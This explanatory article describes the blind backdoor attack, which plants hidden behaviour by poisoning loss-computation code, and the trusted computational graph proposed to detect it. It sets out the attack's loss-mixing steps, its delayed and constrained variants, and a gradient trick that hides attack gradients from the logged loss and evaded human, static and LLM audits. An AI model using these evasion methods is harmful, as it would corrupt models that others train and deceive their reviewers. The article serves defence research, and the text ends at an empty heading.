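# Trusted computational graphs as a defence against tampered training code

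## How training code turns data into a model

A trusted computational graph is a signed record of the operations that an untampered training program performs when it measures a model's error. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) proposed it as a defence against code poisoning, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others use to train models. Such code can teach a model a hidden behaviour while barely changing its accuracy on ordinary data. Whoever runs the training compares each step with the signed record and stops if the two differ. Whether this comparison catches tampering depends on what the training code does at each step and how much of that the software records.

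### One training step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. Training starts from random weights and corrects them over and over, using examples that pair an input with its right answer, the label. The examples come in small groups, or batches. In PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks, the core of a training program is a short loop:

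```
for x, y in batches:             # x: inputs, y: their labels
    scores = model(x)            # forward pass
    loss = loss_function(scores, y)
    loss.backward()              # backward pass
    optimizer.step()             # update the weights
    optimizer.zero_grad()        # clear the gradients
```

The forward pass runs the model on the batch and gives, for each input, one score per possible answer. The loss function compares those scores with the labels and returns the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was on this batch. The backward pass then works back through the same operations to find a gradient for every weight: how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Finally the optimizer turns gradients into new weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, applies

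$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

to each weight $w$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number, the learning rate. (Others, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients.) The last line of the loop is housekeeping: PyTorch adds new gradients to old ones unless the program clears them.

The optimizer updates the weights using the gradients of the loss, and the line that does this doesn't use the inputs or labels directly. The data affects the weights only through the loss, which is a single number, so whoever writes the loss function decides what the model is trained to get right.

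PyTorch's beginner tutorial *Optimizing Model Parameters* trains a small network to sort 60,000 pictures of clothing into ten classes. It uses batches of 64, so one pass through the data takes 938 steps. The first loss on the screen is 2.298, close to the 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) that blind guessing among ten classes would give. After ten passes, the loss is around 0.78 and the model classifies 70.3% of the test pictures correctly. The person running the loop can follow training only through the falling losses on the screen and an accuracy figure after each pass.

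### The computational graph

To run the backward pass, PyTorch needs a record of which operations produced the loss and in what order. This record is a computational graph, with one node for each operation and an edge wherever the result of one operation feeds into another. Autograd, short for automatic gradient, is the part of PyTorch that builds the graph and computes gradients from it.

The software company Red Hat (2026) works through a small example that starts with $x = 2$, multiplies by 3 to get 6, adds 2 to get 8, and squares to get 64. Going backwards, the derivative of the square at 8 is 16. The addition passes 16 on unchanged, and the multiplication by 3 makes it 48. So raising $x$ by 0.01 would raise the result by roughly 0.48. This backward calculation uses the chain rule from school calculus, and autograd needs only the list of operations and a few saved values to apply it.

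A real classifier works the same way with matrices in place of single numbers. Let $X$ hold a batch of $N$ inputs, one per row, and let the model have two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The loss then takes five operations:

1. Matrix multiply: $H = XW_1$.
2. ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero: $A = \max(0, H)$.
3. Matrix multiply: $Z = AW_2$. Each row of $Z$ holds the scores for one input.
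4. Log-softmax, which turns scores into logarithms of probabilities: $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
5. Negative log-likelihood, which picks out the log-probability of the correct label for each input, flips its sign and averages over the batch: $\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p_{n,y_n}$.

Before averaging, an input adds 0.01 to the loss if its correct label gets a probability of 0.99, and 0.69 if the label gets 0.5. Programmers usually write the last two operations as a single call, the cross-entropy loss, which PyTorch defines as this pair.

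Starting at the loss and following the edges back, a program that prints the graph of this network would find:

```
NegativeLogLikelihood
  LogSoftmax
    MatrixMultiply
      ReLU
        MatrixMultiply
          [gradient store for W1]
      [gradient store for W2]
```

The backward pass follows the same route. Write $P$ for the matrix of predicted probabilities and $Y$ for the matrix that has a 1 at each correct label and 0 elsewhere. The two loss operations together give

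$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Z} = \frac{P - Y}{N},$$

and the second matrix multiply splits this into a gradient for its weights, $\partial \ell/\partial W_2 = A^\top \, \partial \ell/\partial Z$, and one for the layer below, $\partial \ell/\partial A = \partial \ell/\partial Z \; W_2^\top$. ReLU lets that second gradient through where $H$ was positive and blocks it elsewhere. The first matrix multiply then gives $\partial \ell/\partial W_1 = X^\top \, \partial \ell/\partial H$. These formulas need $X$, $A$, $W_2$ and the positions where $H$ was positive, so autograd saves them during the forward pass.

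### What autograd records

By default PyTorch does not draw up the graph in advance. It performs each operation as the Python program reaches it, adds a node as it goes, and starts again from nothing at the next step. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* sums up the design as "what you run is what you differentiate". The benefit is that a model can contain ordinary loops and conditions. Red Hat gives the example of a function that either doubles its input or adds one to it, depending on the sign of a running total, for a number of rounds fixed only when the program runs. Three rounds produce one graph and five rounds another. A graph of this kind is therefore a record of a single execution, and it contains nothing about branches that the code might take at some other step. (PyTorch can also export or compile a graph ahead of time, but a program has to ask for that.)

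Autograd also doesn't record everything that runs. It adds an operation to the graph only if recording is switched on and at least one of the operation's inputs requires a gradient, according to PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016), a reference page last updated in June 2026. Model weights require gradients by default, and ordinary data does not. In the five-operation network, the first matrix multiply gets a node because $W_1$ requires a gradient. If the program had first rescaled the pictures in $X$, that rescaling would have left no node.

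PyTorch (2021) explains the source code of the function that multiplies two tensors (arrays of numbers, such as matrices). The function checks whether either tensor requires a gradient. If so, it records the multiplication by creating a node and its edges. It then does the same arithmetic whether or not it created a record.

A programmer can also turn recording off. Inside a "no-grad" block, autograd does not record even operations on the weights, and the `detach` command separates a single tensor from its history. PyTorch's *Automatic Differentiation with torch.autograd* recommends them for freezing part of a model or running a finished model faster. Later calculations can still use the results, but autograd treats them as constants. The optimizer's updates normally run in no-grad mode too, so the graph of a training step ends at the loss and does not include the change to the weights.

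Autograd records the operations through which gradients flow to the weights from the loss. It also records operations on the weights whose results never reach the loss, such as a statistic that the program computes for a log. Following the edges back from the loss reaches only the first kind. In the example network, this finds the five operations and, at the ends, the two nodes where gradients for $W_1$ and $W_2$ collect. The pictures and the labels have no nodes of their own.

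Node types depend on how the programmer wrote the model. A bare matrix multiply creates a node of type `Mm`. PyTorch's built-in linear layer, which also adds a constant to each output, creates one of type `Addmm`.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs with a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car with a model that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. Later, a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign can make the car drive past without stopping. The model still correctly labels every stop sign without a note.

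Let $\theta$ be the honest model and $\theta^*$ the backdoored one. On an ordinary input $x$ with label $y$, both return the right answer, $\theta(x) = \theta^*(x) = y$. On an input $x^*$ that contains the trigger, $\theta^*$ returns the attacker's label $y^*$ instead. Test accuracy distinguishes the two models only if the test data contain the trigger, and the model's owner has no reason to include photos of stop signs with sticky notes on them.

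The attacker in this example tampers with the data. An attacker who alters the loss function can plant the same backdoor without changing the stored data, because the loss code receives the model, the inputs and the labels at every training step.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Defences against tampering borrow some standard tools from cryptography.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

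The holder of a secret key makes a digital signature by combining the key with a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that secret key for exactly that file. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but it is no evidence that the signer read the file carefully or that its contents are harmless.

A commitment is a short value that someone publishes to fix a piece of data without showing it, such as the hash of the data combined with a long random number. When the committer later reveals the data and the random number, anyone can recompute the value to check that the data hasn't been swapped.

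### Who writes the loss function

Many organisations train models on their own machines and private data. Li and colleagues point out that only trusted administrators have access to such a pipeline, which makes it hard for an outsider to plant mislabelled pictures or edit the finished model. But according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, much of the code comes from people other than the pipeline's operators. Industrial systems for tasks like face recognition mix open-source projects that dozens of contributors update frequently, modules from commercial vendors, and in-house code that passes through local or outsourced build tools.

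The loss function is especially easy to leave unread. In textbooks it is one line, but in practice it varies with the model, the data and the task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, at the time the three most popular PyTorch projects on GitHub, and found several loss computations in each, written for particular image and language tasks. Manual code review was the projects' only protection against malicious changes. Each project also had thousands of forks, which are separate copies that others maintain. Many of these were proprietary and had unclear review procedures.

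The automated tests in the three projects checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the tensor), never its value. A loss is normally a single number, so a badly wrong one passes such a test as easily as a correct one. This is partly excusable because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system, so a test for an exact value could fail even when the code was correct. The projects could still have tested the loss on a fixed batch with some margin for error.

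The layout of the code also affects how easily users can inspect the loss. In fairseq and fast.ai, the loss is in its own module, where a curious user could find it. In transformers, each model computed its loss in the same function that ran the forward pass. A user who passes inputs and labels to such a model gets a loss back, and can train on it without ever opening the file that computes it.

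## The attack on the loss computation, 2020 to 2021

Until 2020, research on backdoors gave such a user little reason to open that file. Most known attacks needed either poisoned training data or an untrustworthy trainer, so they did not seem to threaten in-house training on private data. In BadNets, one of the attacks that Li and colleagues survey, the attacker marks and mislabels training pictures, as in the stop-sign example. Another attack, on face recognition, needed only five poisoned pictures in a training set of 600,000. An attacker could also upload a backdoored model for others to download, or run the cloud service that trained a user's model.

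### Malicious training code before 2020

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) had already warned about malicious training code. It considered a provider who writes training code for a client with private data, such as medical images. The client runs the code in a sealed environment, so the code can't send anything out, and the provider never watches it run. Later the provider gets the finished model, or at least permission to query it, and uses it to recover the client's data.

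Two of their methods work through the loss. Training normally minimises

$$\Omega(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)),$$

where the sum is the average loss over the data and $\Omega$ is a regulariser, a penalty that programmers routinely add to stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The malicious code swaps in a different $\Omega$. One version pushes the weights to correlate with the private data, and another pushes their signs (plus or minus) to spell out its bits. To the client, either could pass for one more regularisation technique.

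The models stayed about as accurate as models trained with untampered code. A text classifier with training data encoded in its weights leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues could only query the model. The malicious code had added synthetic pictures to the training data, with labels that encoded the secret data. They reconstructed 17 complete faces from a gender classifier that returned only one bit per query.

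*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) extended the idea to reveal which examples a model had trained on. The poisoned code pairs each training example with a secret second input and trains the model on both, so the attacker can test for the secret input instead of the example. All these attacks steal information, and they are useful to the attacker only if he or she can access the model afterwards.

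### What the blind attacker controls

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov dropped that condition in an attack they posted in May 2020 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. They call it blind because the attacker edits the loss-computation code in a library but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance, so exploiting the backdoor only requires the deployed model to receive an input with that trigger.

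The attacker needs some general knowledge, for instance that people will use the library to classify photographs and which kinds of model they are likely to train. But the attacker doesn't know the learning rate or other settings, and doesn't change the optimizer, the model's architecture or the rest of the program.

Besides the model, the inputs and the labels, the loss code has a criterion, the formula (such as cross-entropy) that compares scores with labels. The malicious version can run the model again and compute gradients. It has no access to the optimizer, though, so in this threat model it affects the weights only through the loss it returns. At each attacked training step, the code carries out these operations:

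1. It computes the ordinary loss on the batch, $\ell_m = L(\theta(x), y)$, where $m$ stands for the main task.
2. It makes a copy of the inputs with the trigger added, $x^* = \mu(x)$, and gives the copies the attacker's labels, $y^* = \nu(y)$.
3. It runs the model on the copies and computes the backdoor loss, $\ell_{m^*} = L(\theta(x^*), y^*)$.
4. If the attacker wants to escape a particular detection method, it also computes an evasion loss, $\ell_{ev}$, which is high when the model shows the signs that the method looks for.
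5. It returns a weighted sum in place of the ordinary loss:

$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*} \; [\, + \; \alpha_2 \ell_{ev} \,].$$

The functions $\mu$ and $\nu$ can be simple. In an image classifier, $\mu$ might overwrite a few pixels in the corner and $\nu$ might replace every label with "hen". Neither depends on what the pictures show, so the attacker can write both without seeing any of them. The poisoned copies exist only in memory, for the length of a training step, so the owner could inspect every file in the dataset and find nothing wrong.

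### Balancing the two losses

The difficult part is choosing the coefficients $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. The model never learns the backdoor if the backdoor loss counts for too little, and if it counts for too much, ordinary accuracy drops and the owner may notice. An attacker who could watch the training would try several values, but a blind attacker has only one attempt. The right values depend on the data and the model, and they can change from step to step because the gradients of the two losses sometimes have opposite signs for the same weight.

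A toy model with two weights shows the problem. Suppose at some step the gradient of the main loss is $(5, 0)$ and the gradient of the backdoor loss is $(-2, 1)$. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the combined gradient is $(1.5, 0.5)$. An update with a learning rate of 0.01 then lowers the main loss by about 0.075 but raises the backdoor loss by about 0.025. With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, the combined gradient is $(0.1, 0.7)$ and both losses fall by about 0.005. A few steps later the gradients will be different, and 0.3 and 0.7 may be a bad choice.

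Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore have the code work out the coefficients while the model is training. They use the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), an existing method for training one model on several tasks. It takes the gradient of each loss and looks for the mixture with the shortest combined gradient:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i \Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \;\; \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

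In the toy example, the optimal weights are exactly 0.3 and 0.7. If the shortest combined gradient is longer than zero, a small enough step against it lowers every one of the losses. If its length is zero, no small step can lower them all at once. The attack code then returns the weighted sum of the losses, and the victim's own backward pass and optimizer use it to update the model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with fixed coefficients on a model that reads two-digit handwritten numbers. One trigger makes it add the digits and another makes it multiply them, so a picture of 73 gives 10 or 21. Accuracy on the main task was 96.04% with MGDA and 94.48% with fixed coefficients. Their text puts the advantage at 3% or more, but the difference between these figures is only 1.56 percentage points, so fixed coefficients were still workable here. MGDA mainly helps a blind attacker by removing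 the need to guess a pair of coefficients for a model and dataset that the attacker will never see.

### What the backdoored models could do

The "calculator" was one of several tasks. In the table below, the first figure in each pair comes from a model trained honestly and the second from a backdoored one.

| Main task | Hidden behaviour | Accuracy on main task | Accuracy on hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
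| Recognise objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Answer "hen" when a pixel pattern is present | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count the people in a photograph | Identify particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | Call any review naming Ed Wood positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

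ImageNet is a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the model on ImageNet from scratch, the backdoor had no visible effect on its ordinary accuracy. They also used the malicious code to fine-tune a pre-trained model. In that setting, either a single changed pixel or a physical feature in the scene could serve as the trigger, and each backdoor reduced ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. BadNets had also used a one-pixel trigger, but on small pictures of single digits.

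The face experiment shows a different kind of harm, a loss of privacy. A model that counts people could be used in a shop or an office without raising privacy concerns, but when the trigger is present, this one reports which of four chosen people is in the picture. The model has only five possible answers (one person, two, and so on up to "five or more"), so the hidden task reuses them as four names and "none of these". At 62%, this is the least reliable of the four backdoors, though a model without the backdoor scores 4%. The attack is also a little less blind than the others, because the code needs to know who appears in a training photograph before it can assign the hidden label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took that information from the photographs' metadata. Without metadata, the attacker would have to include a face-recognition model in the malicious code.

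In the film-review experiment, the training code puts the name of the director Ed Wood into ordinary reviews and labels them positive. Anyone who later mentions him in a review sets off the backdoor without knowing it, so nobody has to tamper with an input after training. The honest model's 53% reflects the fact that around half of all reviews are positive anyway. The backdoor mainly affects negative reviews that mention him, nearly all of which the backdoored model labels positive.

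All of these models are small by today's standards and perform fairly narrow tasks. The experiments show that the method works on image and text classifiers, but not how easily it would carry over to a large language model.

### The cost in time and memory

At each step, the full attack adds a forward pass for the inputs with the trigger, and two more backward passes to compute each loss's gradient for MGDA. The program must also keep a second computational graph in memory, with all its saved values, until the final backward pass has gone through both graphs. A victim who times the training might therefore notice a difference. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe several ways to reduce it.

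Once MGDA has found a good pair of coefficients, the code can reuse them in later steps and skip the two additional backward passes.

The attacker can also make the attack harder to detect by delaying it. A classifier with 1,000 classes starts with a loss near 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), which falls during training. The code can return the normal loss until it drops below a chosen threshold, and add the backdoor only when the model is close to convergence, meaning that further training barely improves it. If the attacker can't guess a suitable threshold, the code can instead start the attack when the loss curve flattens. Most of the run then takes the usual time, and anyone who examines only the first few hundred steps finds normal training.

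The constrained attack, the version with the least overhead, leaves nine batches in ten untouched. In the tenth, it replaces half of the inputs with poisoned ones that carry the trigger, instead of adding a second set. This works because a backdoor is usually much easier to learn than the main task. The model only has to give one fixed answer whenever the trigger is present. Overall, poisoned inputs replace 5% of the honest training data, and the model processes no more inputs than before. On the film-review model, this greatly reduced the overhead, and ordinary accuracy fell by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

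Even the full attack is hard to spot from its running time, because training time and memory use vary with the graphics card, the batch size and many other settings. Larger batches need more memory but finish sooner, and a batch that is too large also crashes an untampered program. To recognise a slowdown, the user has to know how long untampered training takes on the same hardware with the same settings, and for many popular frameworks nobody publishes these figures. A company that retrains the same model every week on the same machines can check against its own records, but if the malicious code was there from the first run, those records already include the overhead.

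### Why existing checks missed it

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack against three classes of existing defence: methods that search for triggers by altering inputs, methods that look for anomalies in the model's behaviour, and methods that limit the influence of unusual training examples. The attack evaded all three. Where this required an evasion loss, the additional term reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

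Software tests that checked only the shape of the loss also missed the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the attack in a commit, a packaged change to a project's code, and it passed all of the project's unit tests. A human reviewer could have caught it by reading the change, since a loss function has no obvious reason to edit its inputs and run the model a second time. These extra operations also add nodes to the computational graph, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov based their proposed defence on those nodes.

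### Compromised machine-learning packages in 2026

The blind attack requires someone to get malicious code into software that other people use to train models. In April 2026 attackers put malicious code into PyTorch Lightning, a popular framework built on PyTorch that runs the training loop so that users don't have to write one.

On 30 April, attackers published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install packages. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, the second appeared 13 minutes after the first and contained the same malicious code, with small changes to avoid detection. Importing the package started a hidden background process that collected access keys for cloud services and GitHub, then used them to publish infected versions of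 other software.

The damage seems to have been limited. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, quotes Microsoft as seeing the activity on only a small number of devices. The maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces, describes credential theft and says the root cause is still under investigation. Neither the advisory nor Sonatype's analysis mentions any change to training or to a loss function, but code that runs on import inside a training program could also replace a loss function.

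LiteLLM is a package that lets programs call many companies' language models in a uniform way. Although it is not a training library, a March 2026 attack on it shows how far malicious code can spread before anyone removes it. The attackers used a stolen access token to publish versions that harvested credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before administrators blocked them, and estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest. The first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes. The malware read private files and sent them to an outside server, which is behaviour that security tools can look for. A poisoned loss function does neither, so it could plausibly go unnoticed for longer.

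Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. They used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious change and to approve it, Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the compromised version stole credentials through Python startup hooks, which run whenever Python starts, even in a program that never imports LiteLLM. The project's official release pipeline signed and published the malicious package like any other release, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum.

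## The trusted computational graph proposed in 2021

The malicious change in the compromised LiteLLM release of October 2026 had been approved and validly signed before anyone downloaded it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already proposed a check that could expose a poisoned loss function even at that stage, without requiring the user to read the code. The blind attack adds a backdoor loss to the ordinary one, and computing the backdoor loss normally takes a second forward pass, which autograd records. The user can therefore run the code, examine the graph attached to the loss it returns, and stop training if the graph contains anything unexpected.

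### The procedure

The proposal has four steps:

1. An expert builds the graph of the honest loss computation and checks that every operation belongs there.
2. The expert serializes the graph, which means writing it out as a file, and signs the file.
3. The project publishes the signed graph together with the model's code.
4. At every training step, the user's program compares the graph attached to the loss with the published one. The two must match exactly.

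In PyTorch, the loss carries a link to the node that produced it, and each node has links to the nodes that feed into it. A comparison program can start at the loss in both graphs, check that the two nodes have the same type and the same number of inputs, and continue along each link until it reaches the gradient stores. The natural place for this is just before the backward pass:

```
loss = library.compute_loss(model, x, y)   # code the user has not read
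if graph_of(loss) != trusted_graph:
    raise SystemExit("unexpected operations in the loss")
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

A mismatch then stops the program before the optimizer applies any gradient from the suspicious loss.

The expert has to review each combination of model and loss function only once, and everyone who trains that combination can use the result. This could matter a lot for projects with thousands of forks, because a fork that doesn't change the loss function could keep the original graph, even if its owners review their other changes carelessly.

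### Thirteen operations instead of five

The two-layer classifier described earlier computes its loss in five operations. Suppose a poisoned loss function returns the weighted sum $\alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$ instead. Following the edges back from the loss now gives:

```
Add
  Multiply by a0
    NegativeLogLikelihood
      LogSoftmax
        MatrixMultiply
          ReLU
            MatrixMultiply
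              [gradient store for W1]
          [gradient store for W2]
  Multiply by a1
    NegativeLogLikelihood
      LogSoftmax
        MatrixMultiply
          ReLU
            MatrixMultiply
              [gradient store for W1]
          [gradient store for W2]
```

This graph has thirteen operations: two sets of five, two multiplications and an addition. A comparison program would stop before it had counted them, since the trusted graph starts with a negative log-likelihood and this one starts with an addition. (Each gradient store appears twice in the printout because two routes lead to it, but each weight matrix still has only one.)

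Some of the malicious code adds no nodes to the graph. Pasting a trigger onto the pictures and changing their labels involves only data, which does not require gradients. The extra backward passes that MGDA uses to choose the coefficients don't appear either, because autograd does not record backward passes by default. But when the code computes the backdoor loss separately, the gradients of that loss reach the weights through a separate series of operations, which autograd does record.

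The difference is larger in a real model. ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, performs 20 convolutions (which slide small filters across the picture), 20 normalisations, 17 ReLUs, eight additions and a few other operations. With the loss, its graph has about 70 nodes. A second forward pass and the weighted sum bring the total to about 145.

### Why counting loss functions is not enough

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reject the simpler check of counting loss nodes, even though the honest graph has one negative log-likelihood and the poisoned graph has two. Their reason is that the attacker's code can compute a loss internally without calling any loss function.

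An attacker can easily hide the backdoor loss from a count of loss nodes by computing its negative log-likelihood by hand. The code picks out the log-probability of each input's label, averages these values and flips the sign. Three ordinary arithmetic nodes then replace the second negative log-likelihood node, so the graph has fifteen operations but only one loss node, as in honest training. The same change would hide the backdoor loss from a program that counts calls to PyTorch's cross-entropy function. Comparing the full graphs would still reveal the second pass through the model.

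### The two assumptions

The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss-computation code, not the optimizer or hyperparameters such as the learning rate. This assumption is necessary because the graph ends at the loss. An attacker who controlled the optimizer could leave the loss unchanged, pass the comparison, and then alter the weights.

The blind attack fits this description, but many attacks on software packages give the attacker more control. Whoever compromised PyTorch Lightning, for example, could have changed the optimizer or deleted the comparison.

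The second assumption is that the attacker can't tamper with the trusted graph. Publishing the graph alongside the code makes it easy to find, but is risky if the same people or systems control both. If the pipeline that signed the malicious LiteLLM package had also signed a trusted graph, the attacker could have recorded a new graph from the poisoned code and had it signed too. The poisoned code would then have matched the trusted graph in every later comparison. The signing key therefore has to be inaccessible to anyone who can release the code, and the expert should not be the code's author.

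### Unit tests and occasional checks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that the comparison can run during every training iteration or as part of a project's unit tests. The second option would be easier to adopt, since many projects already run tests on each change. It would also have improved on the tests in the projects they examined, which checked only shapes. A graph test would catch a backdoor loss active from the first step.

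A unit test of the loss function would not catch a delayed attack. Such a test typically calls the function a few times on a small batch, often with an untrained model. An untrained model's loss is still high, so malicious code that activates only when the loss falls below a threshold produces the honest graph every time. The testers could expose a fixed threshold by loading a trained model, whose loss is low from the start. But code that activates when the loss curve flattens would still pass, because a short test contains no such curve.

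Checking a few random steps of the real training run is better, but still unreliable. Suppose the code adds a backdoor loss to one step in ten, and only during the last tenth of the run. The graph is then wrong in 1% of all steps. If the user checks 20 steps at random, the chance of missing every poisoned one is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%.

The paper calls for the stricter option, a comparison at every iteration, because a backdoor attack can be highly effective even if it runs in only some iterations. A unit test can supplement that comparison but cannot replace it, because it can miss the delayed attack.

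### What the paper demonstrates

The prototype uses Graphviz, an open-source program for drawing diagrams of nodes and arrows, and lets a user display and compare computational graphs. The paper shows one comparison between the graph of an ordinary ResNet18 and that of the same model under the single-pixel attack on ImageNet. The additional operations are visible in the second graph.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do not report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the computational overhead. For the attack they tested, the missing detection rate is the least serious gap, because the attack's separate forward pass always adds nodes to the graph and an exact comparison will find them every time.

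The false-alarm rate matters more, because an exact comparison also raises an alarm when the graph changes for a harmless reason. A team that gets an alarm after every software upgrade will probably turn the check off. One untampered graph and one poisoned graph are too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

Checking the graph probably adds little computing time, because visiting 70 nodes is very little work compared with running a batch of photographs forward and backward through 20 convolutions. Drawing a diagram at every step would take longer, so a practical version would compare the nodes directly and draw a diagram only when it found a difference.

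### Comparison with code review

Code review can cover the whole training program, including the optimizer and the data-loading code, while the graph covers only the loss. However, reviewers can miss malicious code that looks ordinary.

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nearly half require users to run code that comes with the model. The researchers hid an attack in such code. When a victim fine-tunes the model on private data, the code searches the data for secrets such as access keys and trains the model to repeat them in response to particular queries. In their main experiments, the researchers recovered more than 98% of the secrets they had planted in the data.

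They then tested whether automated review would find the attack. Four static analysers, which search source code for suspicious patterns, raised no alerts. The researchers also ran 20 audits with Gemini 3 Pro and 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model recognised the attack in any audit, and both described the code as non-standard engineering or data maintenance. The researchers say that a person who traced the flow of data by hand might still discover it.

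Watching the loss would not have helped much either. The malicious code returns

$$\ell_{return} = \ell_{main} + \big(s - \mathrm{detach}(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is a second loss that carries the attack's gradients. The two terms in the bracket have the same value, so they cancel and the log shows the ordinary loss. In the backward pass, however, autograd treats the detached copy as a constant, and the gradient of $s$ remains. The weights therefore change even though the number on the screen doesn't.

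This formula adds at least a subtraction and an addition to the graph, plus the operations that compute $s$. Li, Zhou and colleagues say a defender could look for their attack in the shape of the autograd graph, but they didn't test such a defence. In their setting the attacker is also the model's author, so a trusted graph would help only if it came from someone else.

Reviewers also have to judge what a piece of code is for. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* calls this the key challenge for automated code inspection, since equally irregular code can be harmless or malicious. The paper's attack adds a second normalisation layer to the model, and legitimate projects sometimes do the same, for example to handle unbalanced data. A program that compares graphs only checks whether the layer is in the reference, so the expert who approves the reference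 has to judge the layer's purpose. If the expert takes the second layer for an ordinary design choice and signs the graph, the comparison will accept it from then on.

### Comparison with testing the finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model can't compare computational graphs from its training, so testing the model may be their only option. However, the blind attack evaded the tests its creators tried.

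There is also a theoretical limit to these tests. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In one of their constructions, the backdoored model checks whether an input contains a hidden digital signature made with the attacker's secret key, and changes its answer if it does. For a tester who can only query the model, finding a single input on which it differs from the honest model would be about as hard as forging a signature.

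The attacker in the proof controls the entire training process, so the proof does not show that a blind attacker could hide a backdoor equally well. It does rule out a general test that could certify any finished model as free of backdoors. Graph comparison avoids this problem because it checks for the operations that train the backdoor into the model, and the user doesn't need to guess the trigger.

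### Certified robustness

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also suggest a second defence, certified robustness. A model $f$ is certifiably robust at an input $x$, within a radius $r$, if there is a proof that

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every change } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r.$$

Many triggers are small changes that produce the attacker's answer on almost any input. If the model's answer provably can't change within the radius, a trigger that fits inside that radius can't work.

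Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe randomized smoothing as a way to blunt backdoors without first detecting them. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Backdoors typically cause abrupt jumps, where two nearly identical inputs get different answers, and the noise tends to smooth these out. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, if the most common answer has a probability $p$ above one half, it cannot change within a radius of

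$$r = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

For example, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ give a radius of 0.64. In a colour picture with values between 0 and 1, turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which is a distance of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so this certificate would not cover even a single-pixel trigger. To cover it with the same noise, $p$ would have to exceed 0.9997.

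The example illustrates Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's concern that a certificate depends on how it measures the size of a change. Changing one pixel is the smallest possible change if size means the number of pixels, but it can be a large one if size means distance. They also point out that certification can damage a model, because some small changes should change the answer. For example, a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7.

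Certification does not help with triggers that are not small changes to the input, such as physical objects in a scene or the name "Ed Wood" in a film review. Graph comparison still works for these triggers because the backdoor loss adds the same operations whatever the trigger means. However, a certificate holds regardless of how the backdoor got into the model, so it would also cover a small trigger that came from poisoned data and left the training graph unchanged.

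### Later work

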